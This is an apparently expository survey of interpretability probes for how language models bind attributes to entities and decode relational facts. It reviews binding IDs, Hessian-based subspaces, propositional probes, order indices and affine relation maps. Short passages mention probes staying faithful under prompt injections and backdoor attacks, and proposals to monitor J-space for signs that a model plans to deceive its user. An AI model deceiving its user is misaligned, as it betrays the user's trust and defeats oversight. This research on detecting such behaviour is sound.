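All these coreference results come from models from 2019 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current ones. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested a related ability in Llama-3.1-70B, using probes for the state of numbered boxes after a series of operations. The last token's vector did not consistently encode the global state. However, those probes recover what has happened to an entity, and the boxes' ID tokens already identify which mentions belong together. Applying the Anna and Beth test to such a model would require a pairwise probe that compares the vector at "she" with the vectors at the two names.

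## Probing for which attribute belongs to which entity

"Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Bangkok" and "Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob lives in Paris" contain the same words, so a probe that only detects which people and cities a text mentions gives the same output for both. The sentences differ only in binding, the link between an entity and something the text says about it. Binding is distinct from coreference, which links two mentions of the same entity.

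Each sentence supplies two true pairs and two false ones made by swapping partners, so no additive score can get all four right. In a causal model, the vector at "Alice" is the same in both sentences, so a score for Alice and a city can change only through the city's vector. A binding probe's data should pair each name with many different cities, because otherwise the probe could learn that Alice usually lives in Paris.

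### Content plus a binding index

Feng and Steinhardt propose that a language model gives each entity and its attribute a shared index, which they call a binding ID. The vectors for entity e and attribute a in the pair with index k are then

x = f_E(e) + b_E(k) and y = f_A(a) + b_A(k),

where f is the content, such as "Alice" or "France", and b is a binding vector that depends only on the index. The binding vectors for entities and attributes can differ, so a probe needs a relation matrix to align them. Substituting both sums into a bilinear score gives four terms:

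x^T M y = f_E^T M f_A + f_E^T M b_A + b_E^T M f_A + b_E^T M b_A.

Only the last term compares the indices. The first could raise the score of stereotyped pairs, such as Pierre with France, and the middle two could raise the score of particular names or countries in particular positions. If M ignores the content directions, the first three terms are zero and the same matrix works for any names in any text.

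### Swapping activations between contexts

Feng and Steinhardt tested the account on LLaMA-30B with contexts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city each person lives in. They also ran the model on a second context with different people and countries. They copied the vectors for one name or country from this run into the first, at every layer, and kept the other context vectors fixed. For names, they also copied the vectors at the next token, because those carried binding information too.

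If the second context begins with someone who lives in Japan, copying "Japan" over "France" should make the model answer "Tokyo" for Alice and leave Bob's answer unchanged. The results followed this pattern. When the experimenters replaced both the first name and the first country, the model gave the new country's capital for the new name, and its predictions for the old name were roughly uniform.

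Feng and Steinhardt tested whether the index was just the token's position in the text by changing the position embeddings so that the two names gradually traded places. The answers hardly changed, whereas a model that stored the binding in position would have reversed them. Moving the countries slightly favoured whichever country came later, regardless of which person it belonged to. Feng and Steinhardt interpret this as a general bias towards later positions.

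These swaps move content and index together. To change the index alone, they estimated the difference between two binding vectors by averaging over many contexts:

Δ_A = average of y in second pairs − average of y in first pairs ≈ b_A(1) − b_A(0).

The content averages out because any country can appear in either place. Adding Δ_A to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should swap their indices. The same method works for people. The table gives accuracy against the original pairing, for questions about the first person and questions about the second.

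| Indices exchanged | Using the estimated difference | Using random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 / 1.00 | – |
| Countries | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| People | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 1.00 |

The last row is the most informative. A second edit of the same kind restored the original answers, which suggests that the near-zero accuracy after the first edit was not simply due to damage to the model. The account predicts this recovery because exchanging both sets of indices makes them match again.

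Binding vectors also appear to form a continuous space. Linear combinations of them worked as new binding vectors, while random vectors did not. The model was worse at distinguishing two indices when their vectors were closer together. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tested, and binding vectors from one task worked in others. But they found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism, so failing to find a shared index with a probe does not show that the model failed to bind.

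### A relation matrix from second derivatives

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, looked for a "binding subspace" instead of fitting M to labelled pairs. In this subspace, "Greg" is similar to "nurse" if Greg is the nurse, but not to the "physicist" in the next sentence. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, describe the algorithm for finding the subspace as Hessian-based, meaning it uses second derivatives.

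The general principle is as follows. Let F(u, v) measure how strongly the model pairs an entity with an attribute after someone adds a small vector u to the entity's representation and v to the attribute's. For small shifts,

F(u, v) ≈ F(0, 0) + g·u + h·v + ½u^T C u + ½v^T D v + u^T H v,

where H_ij = ∂²F/∂u_i∂v_j. The terms with g, h, C and D each depend on one token. Only u^T H v depends on both, so H can serve as the relation matrix of a bilinear score. With e_i as a unit step along coordinate i and ε as a small number, a finite-difference estimate shows why the one-token terms drop out:

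H_ij ≈ [F(εe_i, εe_j) + F(0, 0) − F(εe_i, 0) − F(0, εe_j)]/ε².

This has the same form as the interaction I for swapped pairs, so anything that affects one token alone cancels.

The singular value decomposition ranks the directions by how much they affect binding. It writes H as a sum of terms s_i p_i q_i^T, where p_i is a direction in the entity's vector, q_i a direction in the attribute's, and s_i the strength of their interaction. Keeping the r largest terms gives a low-rank bilinear score:

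score(x, y) = Σ s_i (p_i·x)(q_i·y), for i from 1 to r.

As an invented example in two dimensions, suppose

F(u, v) = 2u₁ + 5v₂ + 3u₁v₁ + 0.1u₂v₂.

The first derivatives are large, but each is taken with respect to a single token. H has 3 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Keeping only the stronger direction, the one with entry 3, gives the score 3x₁y₁. An entity with x₁ = 1 then scores 3 with an attribute that has y₁ = 1 and −3 with one that has y₁ = −1.

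Second derivatives describe the model only near the point where they are computed. If the model assigns almost all probability to one answer, small shifts barely change that probability, and the estimate of H will be mostly noise. A state in which the model assigns similar probabilities to two pairings is a better starting point. The binding space is continuous, which gives some reason to expect a local estimate to hold further away.

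The derivative method has an advantage over a fitted matrix because H comes from the model's own answers, not from labels that a probe could memorise. But if the network encodes a binding that has no effect on F, the derivatives will miss it, while a fitted probe might find it.

### From content probes to propositions

A binding score doesn't identify what the tokens mean, so Feng, Russell and Steinhardt combine it with single-token readouts. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a plain account of the procedure for names and countries:

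1. A name probe reads each token and outputs the people it finds.
2. A country probe does the same for countries.
3. A binding probe compares each name with each country and determines which are bound.
4. Each bound pair becomes a proposition, such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

Probing for content and binding separately requires far fewer probes than probing for whole propositions. In 2021, Belinda Li and colleagues trained probes for the truth of whole propositions, such as whether the chest contains the key. With 100 names and 100 countries, one probe per proposition would require 10,000 probes, compared with 200 content readouts and one binding score. The binding score can also handle a name and country that never appeared together in training.

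An error at any step affects the final propositions. If the name probe misses "Greg", no binding score can recover the name. A rule that assigns each country its best-matching name will also produce a proposition for every country, including Peru in "Greg lives in Italy and has never heard of Peru". Handling such texts requires a threshold on the binding score, set on examples that include countries not linked to any name.

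Feng, Russell and Steinhardt trained the probes on simple English templates, but they still worked on the same information rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish, so they probably did not depend on the templates' exact wording. The decoded propositions also stayed faithful to the text in three settings where the model's answers did not: prompt injections, backdoor attacks and gender bias.

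All of this took place in what the 2024 preprint of *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* calls a closed world, with a finite list of predicates and properties. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* objects that the method is therefore far from being able to reveal propositions nobody anticipated. To detect countries, for example, someone has to decide in advance that they matter and train a country probe.

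### Order of mention as the index

In Feng and Steinhardt's contexts, the first person is always paired with the first country, so an index for "first pair" is indistinguishable from one for "first person mentioned" and "first country mentioned". In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) argue that the models encode this order of mention and that it determines the binding.

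One study used texts that listed seven objects in seven boxes, starting with a clause such as "The coffee is in Box Z" and ending with an unfinished phrase such as "Box Z contains the". It took the vector at the box's letter in that final phrase and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, such as layer 8, the boxes lined up along one direction in order of mention. PCA uses no training labels, so the probe could not have learned the order from them.

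To test whether the direction affects answers, they moved the first box's vector along it in equal steps. In one text, the objects after the coffee were the stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat.

| Steps | Object expected | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stone | stone |
| 2 | map | map |
| 3 | coat | map |
| 4 | string | string |
| 5 | watch | watch |
| 6 | meat | meat |

According to Dai and colleagues, "map" repeats because each place in the order covers a range along the direction, so a step can fall short of the next range or overshoot it. Across many texts, each object's score peaked at roughly the expected number of steps. To separate order from token position, they also built texts with filler words, which move a box later in the text without changing its place in the order.

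An ordering direction allows a readout from a single token. A linear map reads "second" from a box's vector, and the researcher looks up the second object in the text, so the comparison between the tokens happens outside the probe. This method works only if the objects and boxes appear in the same order, as they do in all the template texts above. Dai and colleagues point out that "The coffee and Box Z are scattered around" has an order but no containment. A harder test would list the attributes in a different order from the entities, as in "Alice met Bob. He lives in Thailand and she lives in France." Matching the first person with the first country gives the wrong answer for both people.

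#### Why a bilinear score can fail on an ordering direction

If order is a single number, a bilinear score matches it poorly, for the same reason that it cannot test whether two tokens have the same number. Suppose three people have the codes −1, 0 and 1, and their three countries have the same codes.

| Person | Product with −1, 0, 1 | Minus the squared distance to −1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First (−1) | 1, 0, −1 | 0, −1, −4 |
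| Second (0) | 0, 0, 0 | −1, 0, −1 |
| Third (1) | −1, 0, 1 | −4, −1, 0 |

The product finds the right country for the first and third person but gives all three countries the same score for the second. Adding linear terms doesn't help, because the middle country still cannot score highest. The squared distance gets all three right. With only two people, the codes are −1 and 1 and the product matches both correctly, so a test on two-person contexts would not reveal the problem. A bilinear score can still match three or more entities if their codes lie along a curve in two dimensions, such as an arc.

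### A grid of entities and relations

Texts often attach several attributes to one entity. A table might come from Australia but have a designer from France. "Australia" and "France" then both belong to the table, so an entity index alone cannot distinguish them. Dai and colleagues (2026) propose that the vector at an attribute holds two indices, one for the entity and one for the relation, with each combination forming a cell in a grid.

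They generated texts with three entities and four relations, so each text had 12 attributes. The texts covered five subject areas, such as products and countries or people and jobs, with 1,000 texts in each. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the templates as short narratives to vary the wording. They trained a probe to predict the two indices from the vector at the attribute token in layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The probe was partial least squares regression, a linear method that finds the directions in which the vectors and the indices vary together most strongly.

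Two to five directions were enough to predict both indices almost perfectly, while controls with random labels did badly. Qwen3-8B gave similar results. Plotted along the top two directions, attributes spread out by entity on one axis and by relation on the other. The regression also worked when Dai and colleagues replaced 1, 2, 3 and 4 with unevenly spaced numbers such as 1, 5, 30 and 100, so the vectors seem to encode order more than exact numbers. When they moved an attribute's vector across the plane, the model favoured that attribute most strongly when the vector was inside its original cell. Disturbing the vectors along the fitted directions lowered accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

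The relation index reflects more than the order of the attributes in the sentence. Dai and colleagues shuffled the attributes of the second and third entities without changing their labels, and a regression trained on the shuffled texts predicted the original ones with an R² of about 0.8, and vice versa. The evidence on the entity index is weaker because the example texts finish describing one entity before starting the next, so a count of the entities mentioned so far would give the right index without any binding.

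The fitted directions did not transfer reliably from one subject area to another. Adding a translation vector improved transfer, which Dai and colleagues take as evidence of a shared structure. But their formula defines this vector as the average difference between two areas for attributes in the same cell. If each cell gets its own vector, applying the right one requires knowing the cell that the probe is supposed to predict, and R² will improve almost by construction. Using one vector for all cells would be a fairer test.

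On Re-DocRED, a collection of real documents with annotated relations, R² was highest for the test passages most similar to those in training.

### Comparing the two methods on gender bias

Dai and colleagues report that their index readout beats the derivative-based binding subspace in a comparison using Tulu-2-13B and four-sentence texts. In one text, the first two sentences put a nurse in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, and the last two describe the resident of Singapore as male and the resident of Canada as female. The task is to identify which person "female" refers to. The answer fits the stereotype in half of the conditions and contradicts it in the other half. "Prompting" means asking the model directly.

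| Method | Fits the stereotype | Contradicts the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Derivative-based subspace | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Regression on indices | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Dai and colleagues estimated the first two rows from bar charts in the earlier paper. If each accuracy comes from 400 texts, the size of their evaluation set, the difference of 0.02 in the first column is well within sampling error, but the difference of 0.11 in the second is not. The derivative-based method also lost 10 points when the answer contradicted the stereotype, so it is still biased, though much less than prompting, which lost 44.

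Dai and colleagues trained their regression on labelled entity indices, in texts that followed the test template with different words in the slots. The derivative-based method computes its relation matrix from the model's behaviour, without a label for which entity "female" belongs to. Training with labels on the test template should give the regression an advantage, so the result doesn't show that entity indices better describe how the model binds attributes to entities.

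The template's sentence order is also a problem. In the example, the first gender belongs to the first person and the second gender to the second. If every text follows this order, a regression could score perfectly just by detecting whether a word is in the third or fourth sentence. Swapping the last two sentences in half of the test texts would show whether a probe relies on position or follows the link through Singapore and Canada, because only a probe that relies on position would fall to about 50% accuracy.

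### Three ways to retrieve a partner

Two or three entities are too few to show how binding works in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that order of mention explains only part of the models' behaviour. They describe three kinds of information that a model can use to find an answer:

- **Positional:** the place of the group in the list, such as "second".
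- **Lexical:** the identity of the entity in the question, such as "Ann".
- **Reflexive:** a pointer to the answer token itself, such as "pie".

To separate them, the experimenters copied the vector at the last token from one run into another. The original text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The other text pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The answer after the copy shows which information the model used.

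| Information in the copied vector | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| Positional ("second") | jam |
| Lexical ("Ann") | ale |
| Reflexive ("pie") | pie |
| None of these used | tea |

In gemma-2-2b-it with 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of behaviour in the middle. Many of the remaining answers fell close to the indicated place, so the model's positional information was only approximate. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensated for this. A causal model that combined all three mechanisms had 95% agreement with the language model's next-word probabilities. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

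The reflexive mechanism exists because, in "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" cannot include information about the later word "tea". The model therefore can't answer a question about who loves tea by searching for a name with "tea" attached. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that, in the copying experiment, copying a pointer to "pie" gives the same result as copying a vector that already encodes "pie" as the answer. They ran a separate test to distinguish the two.

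If the lexical mechanism puts information about Tim in the vector at "tea", a linear classifier over a fixed list of names may recover his name from that token alone, without an index. The positional mechanism is weak in the middle of a list, so average accuracy over two or three entities is a poor guide to accuracy on longer texts. Researchers should report accuracy for each position in the list.

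### Several bindings at one token

Each index so far links a token to one pair. But a token's vector can also contain information about other entities. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters in a row. Each description was four sentences long and implied one of 15 traits without naming it. They trained a probe on the layer 45 vectors at the full stops to predict the trait of every character described up to that point.

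The probe has four linear classifiers W_1 to W_4, called slots, and a router R_e for the e-th character that decides how much weight each slot gets:

prediction for character e = softmax(Σ_k α_k W_k^T h), where α = softmax(R_e^T h).

The weights α and the classifiers both take the same vector h as input, so the probe uses a single token but is not linear. It predicted the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's well. Accuracy was lower for characters further back, except the first, whose trait could still be decoded. Separate linear probes for each character and position gave a similar pattern of accuracy, so the result does not depend on the router.

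One slot specialised in the current character and another in the previous one. Their weights were nearly uncorrelated (r = 0.11), so "this character is brave" and "the previous character was brave" have different directions. In a propositional probe, a trait probe trained on both kinds of token might detect "brave" in Bob's description when the trait belongs to Alice, and the binding score would then have to assign one token to two people. Training the content probe only on current characters reduces this risk.

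The previous-character slot helped the model answer who came after Alice or whether two neighbouring characters had conflicting traits. For questions like "Who is the tall one?", the model used only the current-character slot, even though the answer could also be decoded from the previous-character slot. Bogdan and Lindsey then tested sentences that force two bindings onto one token, such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food." Open-weight models performed near chance at identifying who prepares what. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could do it, so some models must have a way to handle two bindings on one token.

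Image models are a more extreme case, because a single summary token may have to represent a whole scene. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) probed this token in the vision model DINOv2-Large for combinations of features, such as a red square or a red circle. For each of 49 objects, it compared a linear probe, a four-layer deep network, and a quadratic probe of the form x^T W x + b. The quadratic probe multiplies the token's vector by itself, so it captures interactions between features within one token instead of between two tokens. The linear probes did worst, and the quadratic ones came close to the deep networks. The paper concludes that most of the readable binding information is quadratic, assuming the deep probes found nearly all of it.

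Perhaps no single token in a language model holds all the bindings. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found that the last token in Llama-3.1-70B does not. It also probed the tokens that name each box, using 100 yes/no classifiers, one for each object. Its metric counts only objects that the text mentions, but the baseline is still high. If every mentioned object is in exactly one of seven boxes, a probe that always answers "not in this box" is right six times out of seven, or 86% of the time.

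### Who did what to whom

"The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor" use the same words but swap the roles. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) probed three models for these roles to find out whether they can be read from J-space, a small part of a model's internal state whose directions each make a particular word more likely. Researchers have proposed monitoring J-space for signs of deception, and such a monitor would need to distinguish a model that plans to deceive the user from a user who plans to deceive the model.

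The sentences used three pairs of people (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) in four grammatical constructions. The experimenters balanced the order of the two people, so word order could not reveal the role. A linear probe predicted whether a chosen target person was the agent, who performs the action, or the patient, who undergoes it. The table gives accuracy at the last token of the sentence, where chance is 0.5.

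| Input to the probe | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Full vector minus its J-space part | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace of the same rank | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space part only | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

A single token is therefore enough to read the role almost perfectly, but not from J-space. Quadratic probes did not recover it from J-space either.

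The near-perfect scores are for people who appeared in the probe's training data. When Dawlah and colleagues tested it on a new pair, accuracy at the last token fell to 0.283. The way they posed the task may explain this failure to transfer. In "The doctor treated the nurse", the right label is "agent" if the target is the doctor and "patient" if it is the nurse, yet the vector at the end of the sentence is the same in both cases. A probe can reach 98.9% only if the target is nearly always the same member of each pair. It can then learn a separate rule for each target, such as the doctor or the teacher, but these rules don't identify the target in a new pair. This accounts for the failure to generalise but not for accuracy below chance, which Dawlah and colleagues attribute to the set-up of the probe.

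Reading the vector at the target person's own token removes this ambiguity, and accuracy on new pairs rose to between 0.594 and 0.644, which is above chance but far below the scores on familiar pairs. A pairwise score that takes both the target's vector and the vector at the end of the sentence would also specify the target. With only three pairs of people, however, any probe would be unlikely to learn a general rule.

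Pushing the model's state along a fitted role direction changed the binding no more than pushing it along a direction for someone absent from the sentence. But a separate check on the editing method failed in all three models, so the edits may have been too weak. In a second intervention, removing the ten most active J-space directions at the target's token lowered Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on roles from 0.990 to 0.740, while its accuracy on a question about the people's professions stayed at 0.920. The other two models showed no damage specific to binding. J-space may therefore matter for binding in one model, even though a probe can barely read the roles from it.

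### When an index readout is enough

An index readout is the simpler choice when the text has a few entities in a known order and the researcher has labelled examples in a similar style. It needs only a linear map for each token, and the resulting numbers can be matched afterwards. It is also better for finding out what a particular token contains, for example whether the vector at "France" identifies both the product and the relation. The test texts should include some in which the attributes come in a different order from their entities, because otherwise the readout may only reflect the order in which the attributes appear.

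A pairwise score is needed when no one can label the indices in advance, or when the probe has to work on texts with unfamiliar names, wording and order, because it only has to learn whether two codes match, not what each one stands for. It is also needed when the question is which entity an attribute belongs to, as in the exchange of binding vectors, where the same country's vector belongs with one person before the edit and with another after it. For two entities, a low-rank bilinear score is a reasonable choice. For longer lists, a squared distance after a linear map is worth comparing with it, since a bilinear score can fail on entities in the middle of the list.

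## Probing for facts that link a subject and an object

A language model can complete "The capital of France is" even if no earlier text states the answer, because its weights store the link between France and Paris. A probe for such facts tests how the object relates to the subject's vector. Researchers have tried affine relation maps, bilinear scores, and offsets that add the same vector to every subject's vector, as the translation score does.

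### An affine map from the model's own derivatives

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, extracted the affine map from the model instead of fitting it to labels. Let x be the vector at the subject's last token in some middle layer, and F(x) the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the object. For "Miles Davis plays the", x is the vector at the end of "Davis", and F(x) is the vector at "the", from which the model predicts "trumpet". F includes everything the network computes in between, so it is highly non-linear, but near a particular subject x₀

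F(x) ≈ F(x₀) + J(x − x₀),

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of F's coordinates with respect to those of x. Multiplying out gives an affine map with W = J and b = F(x₀) − Jx₀. Hernandez and colleagues averaged W and b over eight examples of each relation. For each example, they put the other seven in the prompt so that the model would recognise the relation.

A one-dimensional example shows the effect of averaging. Let F(x) = x + 0.1x², with examples at x = 1 and x = 3. The slopes there are 1.2 and 1.6, which average to W = 1.4, and the biases are −0.1 and −0.9, which average to b = −0.5. The resulting map gives 2.3 at x = 2, close to the true value of 2.4, but 13.5 at x = 10 instead of 20. The map can therefore fit a relation only if F is nearly linear over the range of its subjects.

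The model normalises vectors before and after this computation, and Hernandez and colleagues found that W underestimates how much the output changes. They therefore used βWx + b, with β = 2.25 for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, also rescale the bias, averaging F(x₀) − βJx₀ over the examples. Their formula magnifies only the differences between subjects, while the original also magnifies what the subjects have in common. In the example above, with β = 2 and x = 2, the original formula gives 5.1 and the new one gives 2.1. Anyone who reuses a published β needs to know which formula it belongs to.

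### Faithfulness and causality

Faithfulness is the percentage of new subjects for which the map's output decodes to the same first token as the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.

Causality measures whether the map also works in reverse. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, the experimenters took the output vector o′ for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and the output vector o for Davis, and computed

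Δx = W⁺(o′ − o).

They added Δx to Davis's vector and counted the edit as a success if "guitar" became the model's top prediction. W⁺ is a low-rank pseudoinverse, which omits directions that W scales by very little because they would otherwise dominate the edit. For example, if W scales one direction by 2 and another by 0.01, changing the output by 1 along each takes steps of 0.5 and 100, respectively.

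The data covered 47 relations: 26 factual, 8 about common sense, 6 linguistic and 7 about social biases. Hernandez and colleagues kept only the facts that GPT-J predicted correctly, 5,474 of 11,089. Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations.

They found that the map did better than four alternatives: decoding the subject's vector directly, adding a fixed vector, fitting a linear regression to eight examples, and applying the affine method to the subject's input embedding. The input embedding result shows that the map depends on information that earlier layers add to the subject. The regression result is less informative, because eight pairs can determine a matrix along at most eight directions, while each Jacobian supplies a complete matrix.

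Causality was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation. One likely reason is that the rest of the network processes the edited vector and can correct small errors, whereas nothing corrects the map's output. The two measures had a correlation of 0.84 across relations when the experimenters chose the layer and rank that gave the best causality. The agreement was not as strong when they chose settings for faithfulness.

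The map can also recover a fact that the model's answer contradicts. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood such as "The capital city of England is Oslo" twice, and then asked it to complete the sentence again. GPT-J's top answer was true only 2% of the time. The affine map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases and in the top three in 71%.

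### Which relations fit

The map's success varies widely between relations that look alike. For the relation between companies and their chief executives, no method exceeded 6% faithfulness, although GPT-J named the right person for 69 companies. Rohweder and colleagues found a similar range in OLMo-3-7B, from 87.5% for the capitals of countries to 7.5% for people's fathers. They chose the layer and β from 36 combinations using the same subjects they scored, so these figures are somewhat inflated. The 87.5% for capitals represents 21 of only 24 countries.

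Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the relations with the worst results had names of people or companies as objects. They suggest that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

Rohweder and colleagues argue that the subject matters more than the relation. They averaged Jacobians over entities of the same type as the subject, such as other countries, using only the prompt "{} is known for". They applied the result to each subject and checked how highly it ranked the model's answer to a specific question. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74, although the method used no information about the relation. On this account, the affine map works when the answer is already prominent among the model's associations with the subject.

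The correlation was weaker in the other six models they tested, between 0.43 and 0.69. In Qwen3 8B, directly decoding the subject's vector predicted faithfulness better, with a correlation of 0.79. Prominence also fails to explain the most extreme relations. Faithfulness for fathers was 38 percentage points below the level predicted from the subjects' vectors, while faithfulness for the relation between a name and its gender was 29 points above. A map can do well on gender by choosing between two answers, whereas nearly every person has a different father. Another possible explanation is how often the object appears in OLMo's training data, which had a correlation of 0.57 with faithfulness.

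Scoring only the first token distorts some of these results. When Rohweder and colleagues asked OLMo which university each person had attended, its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that always produced this token would match the model more than half the time without ever identifying the university. For people's mothers, 61% of the distinct names share a first token with another name. A pairwise probe can avoid this problem by using the vector at the end of the object's full name.

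### What the matrix and the bias contribute

Rohweder and colleagues also tested whether W contains the relation. Each map's prediction is the sum of a matrix product, which depends on the subject, and a constant bias. They added the bias from one relation's map to the matrix product from another's, for example the bias for capitals to the product for largest cities. The test used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The table gives the number of correct answers.

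| Relation | Subjects | Own subject part | Other relation's subject part | Bias alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Position in a sport | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

Using the wrong matrix made no difference for capitals and little for sports. The matrix for largest cities supplied the information about each country, and the bias selected its capital. The drop from 12 to 8 for largest cities may mean that the matrices contain something specific to their relations, but a difference of four countries is too small to be sure.

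When an affine map is used as a pairwise score, (Wx + b)·y, the bias term b·y depends only on the object, while (Wx)·y depends on both subject and object. If b encodes most of the relation, b·y identifies which cities are capitals, and (Wx)·y mainly measures whether a city is associated with the country. Such a score can be accurate even though (Wx)·y is much the same for several relations.

*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* supports this reading with a larger comparison. It applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and concluded that the maps extract recurring, coarse-grained properties instead of distinct relations. Those shared properties also explain why a small tensor network could compress many maps together with little loss of accuracy.

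### Adding a single vector

In 2023, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick proposed that language models resolve some relations by adding a vector, much as older word embeddings could solve analogies by vector arithmetic. If adding the same vector v to the representations of France and Italy gives those of Paris and Rome, then v represents "capital of".

Hernandez and colleagues found that adding a fixed vector was much less faithful than their affine map, which is evidence against offsets as a general account of relations. But their offset had to map a subject's vector in a middle layer to an output vector in the final layer. The same direction may represent different things in those two layers, and an offset cannot correct for that. Using two vectors from the same layer would have been a fairer test of whether a fixed offset can represent a relation.

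Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, observed an offset develop during training. They trained a one-layer transformer on invented facts about two groups of ten entities. Both groups had the same pattern of relations, so each entity in one group had a counterpart in the other, as the sun in the solar system corresponds to the nucleus in an atom. They used a special token f to request an entity's counterpart, and tested the model on pairs it had not seen together.

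The model learned to answer in two steps. Attention first copied information about the entity to the position of f. The network then added this to f's own vector, and the sum approximated the counterpart:

y ≈ x + f.

The cosine similarity between f and the difference y − x rose with the model's probability for the right answer. A one-to-one match between two separate groups is well suited to an offset. The default test set contained only one pair in each run, 10% of the ten counterpart pairs.

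Minegishi and colleagues looked for similar signs in two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, by describing a small puzzle of this kind in the prompt. In the later layers, the vectors of counterparts moved closer together as the right answer became more likely. They measured closeness with the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between counterparts. But low energy is weak evidence of a shared offset. Two pairs with differences of (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) have an energy of only 0.02 but no shared offset, while two pairs that both differ by (5, 0) share an offset exactly and have an energy of 50.

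### Relational linearity across layers

*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (May 2026) trained a linear readout instead of using derivatives, as Hernandez and colleagues had. It covered four properties of sentences: language, tense, whether the sentence is fact or opinion, and whether it is true. These are relations only in a broad sense, because each links a sentence to one of 2 to 20 possible answers, so the results do not directly concern facts about entities.

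The experimenters asked the model a question about each sentence and recorded its probability for each answer. They then gave the model the sentence without the question and trained a linear classifier on the resulting vector to reproduce those probabilities. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities and the classifier's. They trained on 80% of the roughly 8,000 to 10,000 sentences for each property. As a control, they trained the same classifier on vectors shuffled among the sentences.

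The table gives results for the middle layer of each model. F1 measures agreement with the model's own top answer.

| Property | Llama-3.1-8B, shuffled vectors, F1 | Llama-3.1-8B, F1 | Llama-3.1-8B, divergence | Gemma-2-2B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Tense | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Fact or opinion | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Truth | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

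The classifier can agree with a model even when the model is wrong. It predicted Llama's answers about fact or opinion well, although Llama's F1 on that question was 0.63, slightly below the 0.64 from always choosing the more common answer. Gemma gave nearly the same probabilities for every sentence on this question, so a classifier had little variation to predict.

Linearity also depended on the layer. In Llama, the classifier agreed with the model about language and tense from the early layers, while agreement about opinion and truth peaked in the middle layers. The divergence often increased again in the last layers, although agreement on the top answer remained high. Hernandez and colleagues had found a sharper decline in GPT-J. Their map for the sport that a person plays worked from layer 7 to layer 17, then its faithfulness fell sharply. They suggest that late layers replace information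 about the subject with information about the next word. When they removed the words between subject and object, so that the object was the next word, faithfulness kept improving in the later layers.

The wording of the question had little effect on Llama's results for truth, with an F1 of 0.93 or 0.94 whether the possible answers were "true" and "false", "valid" and "invalid", or "yes" and "no". When the question was about a sentence's language, asking it in Italian instead of English lowered the F1 from 0.98 to 0.90.

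*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* also tested the derivative-based map, which came close to the trained classifier only for truth. The paper concludes that derivatives miss some linear structure. But the derivative estimates used five sentences, while the classifier was trained on thousands. The two methods also used different prompts, and the models sometimes responded differently to them. The comparison therefore does not separate the quality of the methods from the amount of data. It does show that the failure of a derivative-based map is poor evidence that a linear readout is impossible.

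### Three probes on invented families

*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* compares an affine map, an offset and a bilinear score on the same models. The reversal curse is the tendency of language models trained on "A is B" to fail to infer "B is A". For example, a model may correctly state that Tom is Maria's son but fail to name Tom's mother.

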